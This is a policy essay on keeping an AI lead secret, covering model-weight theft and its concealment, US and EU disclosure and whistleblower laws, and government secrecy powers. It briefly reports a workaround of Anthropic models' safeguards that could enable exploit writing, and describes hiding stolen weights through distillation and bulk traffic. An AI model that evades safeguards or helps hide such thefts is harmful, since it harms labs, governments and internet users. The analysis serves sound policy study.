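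The case for trying to protect weights from a major state is fairly good, as long as the model stays inside the lab. The pessimists have a stronger case about methods and about models on sale. On either view, in the next few years a government should not count on a private lab to keep out a state that makes the theft its top priority.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Suppose Chinese labs are eight months behind the best released American model. Stealing the weights on the day of release would give China the model eight months before its own labs could match it. Each month of delay would shorten that advantage by a month, so a theft six months after release would gain China only two months. A theft three months before release would gain it 11.

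The most valuable target is therefore an unreleased model, as The Cipher Brief also argues. The $1 billion operation that Thiergart and colleagues imagine would cost about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in six months, but it could still be a poor bargain if the stolen model were nearly out of date.

A thief could make the advantage last longer by training smaller models on the stolen one's answers, without the limits that a paid account imposes. These models could be cheaper to run on China's scarcer chips. The advantage could also last longer if the stolen weights contain clues to how the lab made them. However, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that labs could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true, so that a government would hesitate to use a stolen model for anything important.

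The bigger exception is a model that can do AI research. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe, but that stealing an automated researcher could eliminate the American lead. If such a model made Chinese research 50% faster while American labs continued at their present pace, China would make 12 months of progress in eight months. That would cut an eight-month gap to four, even after the stolen model was out of date. The effect would depend on how many chips China could spare to run the model. This exception becomes more relevant as AI does more of the labs' research.

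Rapid replacement of models also matters less if an intruder keeps access to a lab's servers and can take each new model as it appears. A government would therefore value lasting access far more than a single copy.

### Whether anyone would notice

RAND reports that most of the skilled groups that carry out such attacks remain undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that discovered a break-in after two years would learn of it long after the stolen model had stopped being useful. No state has been proven to have stolen frontier weights, but that is only weak evidence that none has, especially since such weights have been worth stealing for only a few years.

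Even slow and simple thefts can go unnoticed for a while. Google detected Ding's copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but prosecutors didn't charge him until almost two years after the thefts began. The public learned about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI about a year later. Because weights files are so large, copying one should be easier to spot than copying a document, provided the lab limits and monitors how much data leaves. Without such limits, a terabyte could go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic of a busy service.

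The thief could still reveal the theft by using the model too openly. If a Chinese company released a copy of Claude under another name, Anthropic could compare the two models' answers and would probably recognise the copy. A government could avoid this by keeping the model for its own hackers and researchers. It could also release only a model trained on the stolen one's answers. American investigators might then blame ordinary distillation through fraudulent accounts, which they already know is happening.

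An undetected theft would also mislead the American government about its lead. Officials might believe they were eight months ahead while China was already using the same model, and every measure based on released Chinese models would support that false belief.

A rival can photograph a data center but cannot carry it away. Model weights can be copied, but they are the easiest part of a lead to hide, because a file of weights gives off no heat, appears in no securities filing and looks the same from outside whatever the model can do. They are also the most damaging part to lose, because a single copy gives a rival with enough chips the finished result of the leader's compute, data and methods on the day it arrives.

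## Laws that require disclosure and protect whistleblowers

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require frontier AI developers to report on the dangers of their models, and California protects some employees who report a danger that their company has kept secret. These rules mostly cover risks rather than how the models are built, but information about how a model could be misused is also evidence of how capable it is.

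### What developers must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

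New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

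The European Union's AI Act has special rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union, with the code |
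|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Report on each new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate report |
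| Serious incidents | Confidential, within 15 days | Confidential, within 72 hours | Confidential, within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The public reports required in California and New York reveal little about how a model was built. A large developer must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and summarise its risk assessments and their results. Neither state requires the reports to include the model's size, its training data or the compute used to train it.

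Both states also require this report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and sharing the model with outside testers does not count. So a lab can use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing anything about it. But it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. If a lab held a model back for eight months, officials in California might read about it two or three times before the public knew it existed. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but a late amendment made them confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis.

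European officials can learn much more about how a model is built. The AI Act lets the AI Office request a model's architecture, number of weights, training techniques and the compute used. The office must keep trade secrets confidential, but it is accountable to the EU, not the US government. The Act generally does not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

The laws also differ on stolen weights. Under SB 53, a lab must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so a lab that caught a foreign spy copying its best model would usually not have to tell California. Under the European code, labs should report such a theft within five days. In practice, the AI Office may not hear about every incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether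 it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

### Federal attempts to override the states

No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes three federal efforts to limit them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules could displace some state laws.

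Several bills would go further. A bipartisan House draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but stop states from regulating model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

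The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control Congress from January, though Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a presidential veto.

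The choice between these bills would matter a great deal to a government that wanted secrecy. If federal law replaced the state rules entirely, a single federal office could receive every report and decide what to release. If federal law only set a minimum, California could keep collecting information about unreleased models and vote to publish more of it.

### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where this is necessary for any of five reasons, and the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act uses almost the same words:

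- *Trade secrets.* A developer could remove a detail of its training method that slipped into a risk assessment.
- *Cybersecurity.* The framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, but it can leave out anything that would help an attacker.
- *Public safety.* This would cover, for example, the exact instructions that made a model help with a biological weapon.
- *The national security of the United States.* Neither law defines this. The information does not have to be classified, and no official has to confirm that it is sensitive.
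- *Compliance with other laws.* If a federal law forbids disclosure, the developer can obey it without breaking the state's rules.

In every case, the developer decides what to redact without needing approval in advance. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a notice about national security redactions could be almost empty. It must also keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can sue later, and a court would then decide whether the redactions were necessary. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

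The clause lets the developer decide what to remove, whereas under the securities rules a federal agency decides whether material is classified. A lab that wants to help the government keep a secret can use the clause, but the government can't use it to silence a lab that would rather publish, because the clause permits removal without requiring it.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore write secrecy into a contract and exempt that work from the state's reporting duties, including the duty to file confidential reports. The RAISE Act has no such clause, although valid federal law would still override it. Both laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk.

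Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab can redact a dangerous capability from a report, but it would break the law if, to mislead a foreign rival, it published a report saying the model lacked that capability.

European officials see more, because developers that signed the code give the AI Office their full model reports, except where their own country's national security laws require redactions. The United States could therefore limit what the office receives from American developers by passing a law or classifying the information.

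CCIA, a technology trade group, objects to making developers justify each redaction and would rather exempt trade secrets and other confidential information from disclosure altogether. The objection has some merit, since a rival could learn from an explanation that a particular section contained a secret worth protecting. But without an explanation, the public could not tell whether a redaction was necessary or just hid something embarrassing.

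### Who may speak up

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to show that ordinary whistleblower rules leave a gap, because they protect people who report illegal conduct and much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal.

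SB 53 partly fills this gap. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee may tell a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority, but the law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

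It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains the model and notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects anyone who reports a legal violation. The late amendments removed contractors as well. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that these changes left the protections much weaker than they look. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section at all.

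A federal bill would protect more people, including contractors and former employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Republican Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties, would bar employers from punishing people who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities. It would count failure to deal with a serious danger as a violation even if the conduct is legal.

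LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that the Senate sent the bill to a committee on May 15, 2025, and lists no action since, as of June 2026. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

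### One employee and two kinds of secret

Suppose an employee of a California lab tests a model that the public has never heard of. The results suggest that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and managers keep expanding its use inside the company anyway. If the model is only a company secret, the employee can take these steps:

1. The employee checks whether SB 53 applies. A safety tester almost certainly counts as a covered employee.
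2. The employee reports the danger through the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company has to send an update each month and show the reports to its directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses.
3. If nothing changes, or without waiting, the employee tells the attorney general or a federal authority. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent this. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it is exempt from public records requests.
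4. If the company fires the employee, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

Each step takes the concern to someone with more power over the company, and the model can stay secret throughout.

Now suppose the lab built the same model under a Defense Department contract that makes it classified. The employee cannot tell California's attorney general the details, because only people with the right clearance and a need to know may hear them. The contract may also have switched off SB 53. These steps remain:

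1. The employee tells a cleared manager, or the officials who oversee the contract.
2. The employee goes to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff can handle classified material. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
3. The employee takes the matter to cleared members of Congress through a secure channel. If it concerns intelligence work, a 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency another seven to send it to the intelligence committees.
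4. If the company or the department retaliates, the employee complains to the inspector general. But the employee may already have lost the security clearance needed for the job, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988 the courts have generally refused to review such decisions on their merits.

An employee who told a newspaper about the company secret could be fired and sued. An employee who told a newspaper about the classified model could go to prison, and the Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

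The classified route also depends heavily on the executive branch, which may be the body at fault. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence chief withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received it after about six weeks instead of three. Lawmakers have since given inspectors general the final say on urgency, but the president can still dismiss them, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A complaint about a dangerous AI model could lead to a similar dispute over whether it concerns an intelligence activity.

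### Whether disclosure helps rivals more than silence does

The case against disclosure is strongest for the technical documents that European officials can request, since these describe how a developer designed and trained its model. Risk assessments reveal less, but they do show how capable a model is. A report that a new model could find serious software flaws without help would be a hint like the one o1's release gave.

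Confidential reports can also leak. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The office had strong reason to protect its files, which included background checks on people with security clearances. From January, summaries about unreleased models will go to an emergency-services office in California and a financial regulator in New York. Neither has much experience of keeping secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and their files could be easier for a spy to reach than a lab's.

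However, most of what the state laws make public was already public. The major labs were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, as the law acknowledges, and anyone can test a released model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states and several foreign governments share an emphasis on published frameworks. Repealing one law would therefore remove little from public view.

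Supporters of disclosure also argue that employees with no lawful way to raise a concern will leak, and that a leak does more damage than a report. Edward Snowden, a contractor, said official channels would not have protected him. The House Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had taken 1.5 million documents and that most had nothing to do with privacy. The committee was hostile to Snowden, but the volume it described supports the argument, since a report to an inspector general about one surveillance programme would have needed only a few of those documents.

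An official channel for reporting concerns can prevent leaks only if people trust it. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped an inspector general's inquiry into a wasteful programme before speaking to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 and dropped those charges a year later. Snowden cited the case as a reason not to rely on official channels. These two cases suggest that a formal channel prevents few leaks if it doesn't work in practice, but they can't show how many a good one would prevent.

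The argument that disclosure shows rivals how to catch up looks weak for the state laws. It is stronger for European technical documents and the confidential summaries, because these could be stolen from the office that holds them. That risk is a reason to choose the recipient carefully, as most of the proposed compromises do.

In 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed one such compromise in an open letter. They wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and accepted that employees should use this process, if it existed, before going public. Supporters of the federal whistleblower bill make a similar case, and one quoted by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) calls it a "safety valve" that would bring national security concerns to regulators in time. Another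 House bill would require developers themselves to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

If the information were classified, the recipient would need cleared staff and enough independence to criticise the government. The NSA, which conducts undisclosed reviews of models, has the cleared staff but not the independence. A closer precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the plants that make American nuclear weapons. Its experts can see secret information, and it publishes its recommendations with the classified parts removed. A similar board for AI could tell the public that a secret project had a safety problem without describing the model. But Congress did not let the nuclear board judge the safety of the weapons themselves, whereas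 an AI board would most need to check the model itself.

### What comes out in court

A lawsuit can force a lab to reveal information that no disclosure law covers. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. The material only has to be relevant and proportionate to what is at stake, so a lab cannot withhold it merely because it is a trade secret.

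Copyright cases have already exposed some labs' training data. Authors who sued Meta obtained internal messages about downloading pirated books. In a similar case against Anthropic, filings that became public in January 2026 described Project Panama, a plan to buy books, cut off their bindings and scan them. One planning document said the company did not want anyone to know about the project.

But discovery seldom gives a rival a usable method. A judge can restrict sensitive papers to the other side's lawyers and outside experts, who often have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. If a document later becomes evidence in open court, the judge decides whether to seal it, and trade secrets usually qualify. The process is also slow. The public learned of Project Panama about two years after it began, and the present lead over China is much shorter than that. Discovery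 does let more people learn a secret, but the lawyers and experts could lose their careers if they breach the judge's order.

The federal government can keep evidence out of a case by claiming the state secrets privilege, even if it is not a party. The head of the relevant department must make the claim personally, and a judge decides whether to accept it, sometimes without seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court set out these rules in 1953, in a case about a bomber that had crashed while testing secret equipment. Three widows wanted the accident report, and the Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. The report, which became public almost half a century later, described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

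## Secrecy imposed on private labs: orders, licences and clearances

The state secrets privilege can keep a lab's secrets out of a courtroom, but it doesn't stop researchers from publishing, changing jobs or talking. The US government has other powers that can stop them while leaving the company in private hands. Congress and past presidents designed these powers for patents, nuclear weapons, exports and government contractors, so they are a poor fit for a lab that funds its own research.

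### What the existing powers can reach

| Power | A training method | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Only if the lab applies for a patent | No |
| "Born secret" rule | No | Only, perhaps, if the model contains nuclear weapons data |
| Export licence | Yes, until someone publishes it, but only to keep it from foreigners | Yes, with the same limits |
| Security clearance | Only if the government can classify it | Only if the government can classify them |
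| Contract | Yes, if the lab agrees | Yes, if the lab agrees |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government had no part in the work. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Roughly 6,000 of these orders are in force.

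A lab can avoid the law by never applying for a patent. Labs have good reason to treat their best methods as trade secrets anyway, because a patent must explain how the invention works. A secrecy order can also draw attention to the invention. In 1978 the patent office imposed one on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

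The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel from the moment anyone thinks of it, so lawyers call this information "born secret". The restriction applies even to a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home.

The rule has had one serious test, in March 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from published material and interviews. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Chuck Hansen, with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeal court decided whether the Constitution lets the government restrict ideas that citizens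 work out for themselves.

The Act would cover a warhead design that an AI model produced, but not a better way of training models. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define the knowledge it restricts. "Methods that make AI more capable" is a far broader category than nuclear weapons design and would include a large part of computer science.

Export controls fit AI better. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed technology abroad. Sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export, unless the person is a permanent resident. A January 2025 rule extended these controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI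 Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Export licensing does not prevent Americans from sharing a method with one another or taking it to another American company. Export rules also generally no longer apply to information once its owner has published it, so they cannot stop a lab that wants to publish.

People with security clearances sign a lifelong promise to protect classified information. But the government can rarely classify what a lab develops with its own money, so clearances do little to protect a lab's own secrets unless it has a government contract. Requiring clearances also excludes most foreign researchers, because normally only American citizens can get them.

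A contract can cover almost anything, because the lab agrees to the terms. The government can have the work classified, limit it to cleared staff, decide where the weights are stored and require its approval for publications. Courts enforce such promises strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had broken his agreement to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed classified information. But a lab can turn a contract down or do its most valuable work outside it.

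### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption software with export licences, under rules that treated it as a weapon. The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

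The government also tried to build its own access into encryption. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt communications while government agencies held the keys. Technology companies objected, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip. In 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

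These controls failed largely because the knowledge was already public and foreign companies could sell the same products. An unpublished training method or a file of weights would be easier to contain. The free speech problem would remain for methods, since a researcher can explain a method in words and American courts are very reluctant to ban a publication in advance. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled.

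### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, it followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The government was trying to limit access to this ability, not hide a lead, but the order still gives some idea of how well such a restriction works.

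Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. It did so within hours, according to Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, but it also announced the order publicly. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It revoked the whole order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

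The government can take a model off the market almost overnight, but it can't easily block only foreigners from using it. This is a bigger problem inside a lab, because a company can switch off a product for 18 days but would struggle to develop the next one if many of its researchers weren't allowed to use the current one. If the government treated every unpublished training method as controlled technology, labs would have to check the nationality of everyone in a meeting where those methods were discussed. The exemption for permanent residents would help, but probably not enough for a lab that recruits from all over the world.

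The legal basis was also doubtful. The department relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown says that treating a model itself as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating its use over the internet as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government revoked it before a court had much time to examine it.

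An order that covered only the weights would be on firmer ground, because sending a file abroad is much closer to an ordinary export.

Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive because export law has long covered intangible technology and it made sense to stop access first and argue about the details later. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and that competitors' models could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. A government trying to hide a lead could hardly offer such a process, because explaining its decision would reveal what it was hiding.

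Another developer acted without an order, saying on June 26 that it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

A few months later, labs and officials tried to keep an actual discovery secret. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discovery in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

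Much of the rest of the story comes from anonymous sources, and most of it appeared in two reports on December 6. Reuters published one, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and Axios published the other, VandeHei's (2026) *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Both concern the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The Information had published the first press report, *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, six days earlier.

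| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The labs and the Trump administration begin private talks about encryption | VandeHei, without a named source |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI-powered cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source, speaking to Reuters |
| November | Google's research of this kind comes almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources, speaking to Reuters |
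| November 30 | The press reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop such work | An internal message seen by The Information |
| December 2 | The NSA warns that AI companies have made discoveries affecting encryption now in use | Public announcement |
| December 3 | The press reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research | Unnamed sources, speaking to the New York Times |
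| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their unreleased models found the weaknesses | Joint statement |
| December 6 | The press reports that the NSA wants clearances and a first look at new findings | Unnamed sources, speaking to Reuters |

The pauses are likely but unconfirmed. Reuters' sources said that all three labs had stopped at the NSA's request, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The joint statement mentions restricted access to the findings, tighter security around the strongest models and new safeguards to stop models from helping to develop attacks, but it does not announce a pause.

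There is also no public sign that the government used any formal power. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the NSA's move as a directive but notes that its legal authority is unclear. Reuters' sources called it a request, which would mean the labs kept the secret voluntarily.

### What stayed secret and what came out

By the time of the joint statement, neither lab had published how its models found the weaknesses, and both were withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. If the talks did begin in the summer, the public had not known the methods for at least three months, although a foreign intelligence service might have learned more.

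News of a discovery came out much sooner than the labs intended, or at least before they were willing to confirm it. The first leak concerned an instruction from OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who had told researchers to stop using the company's models on problems that might break encryption. In *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research*, Faisal (2026) reports that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A lab can limit knowledge of a discovery to a handful of people, but it has to give an order to stop the research to everyone who might otherwise do it.

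Outsiders had already become suspicious without a leak, because of results that OpenAI itself publicized. In October the company published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and some of the world's leading cryptographers worried about what such a model might do to encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

The NSA's official warning on December 2 named no companies or algorithms. As Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the agency also did not say whether it meant discoveries beyond those already public. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside experts judged the attack even less practical than existing ones. A reader could have assumed the NSA was reacting to that disclosure.

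The ambiguity lasted about a day, because the NSA had briefed other companies and an allied government so that they could prepare, and some of the people it briefed spoke publicly. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been briefed on something urgent and advised people to assume that the warning applied to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to posts collected in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. GCHQ had discovered RSA first, and elliptic curves are the basis of a newer family of methods. Together they protect most of the world's online traffic.

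On December 3 the Financial Times reported that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper the discovery was new and "valid". Within six days of the first report, a foreign government could read that unreleased models at these two labs had made the discoveries, and which algorithms were probably affected. It would still lack the method, but it would know where to look and that a good enough model could succeed.

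The partial disclosure also unsettled markets. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns the coins, fell almost 14% on December 3 before recovering to $54,265, down just over 8% on the day, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Early on December 5 it dropped below $41,000, about half its price on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

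The warning cannot explain the whole fall. By these figures, the price had already dropped from about $82,000 on November 4 to $59,000 just before the drop on December 3, which was more than half of the decline. Investors were also worried about interest rates. But uncertainty probably made the reaction worse, because American agencies were urging an immediate upgrade while saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and investors could not check how serious the problem was.

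### Two labs and a short monopoly

Even if nobody had talked, neither lab would have been the only one with such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, "in recent months" according to their statement. They may not have found the same weaknesses, and the statement does not give the time between the discoveries. But both had results serious enough to report to the government at about the same time, so unaided discovery (D in the earlier formula) may take only months for findings like these.

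A Chinese lab might need longer, because its models are weaker. If a discovery mostly requires a model of a certain strength, a country eight months behind could make the same discovery about eight months later, without stealing anything. The lab could take less time if the public reports led it to concentrate on RSA and elliptic curves, or more if the method depends on expertise that only the American teams have.

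For two other reasons, the case is an imperfect test of whether a lead can be kept secret. First, someone had to disclose the problem eventually, because banks, governments and software companies would replace their encryption only if they were told to. Nobody would have to disclose a more efficient way to train a model, so it might stay secret for longer. Second, the labs had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, since careless publication could have harmed almost everyone who uses the internet, including their own customers. They would have less reason to cooperate if the government asked them to hide a profitable product.

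The response also included a pause in research. A lab can keep improving while it hides a finding, but if it pauses the research, a rival that carries on gains a month for every month of the pause. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months is about two-thirds of a 90-day lead, or a quarter of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured in the spring. Neither the 90-day nor the eight-month figure measures skill at cryptography in particular, and the labs kept developing their models in other fields, so the loss to the overall lead was surely smaller.

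VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. A pause makes some sense if theft is the main danger, because spies cannot steal results that don't exist, but much less if Chinese labs are likely to find the same weaknesses themselves.

### The NSA's proposed rules

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown AI companies three proposals. People doing sensitive cryptography work in the industry would need security clearances, the companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the agency would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

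The last two measures would mostly make existing practice compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards on their models, and they gave the government their findings before the public heard of them. A first look would give officials time to decide what to hold back, though it would not itself keep anything secret.

The clearance rule would be a much bigger change. The government often requires clearances from companies that do sensitive work for it, but it has seldom used them to restrict theoretical science. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and lose the right to see it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or leave the research to Americans. In June the government had to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff from its order on Mythos 5 after two weeks, so it might make many exceptions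 here too.

The most quoted objection comes from Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, who told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Soghoian expects foreign AI companies to continue any research that Americans have to stop. Castro, who works at a Washington think tank, adds that fewer American researchers would be looking for weaknesses, which would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

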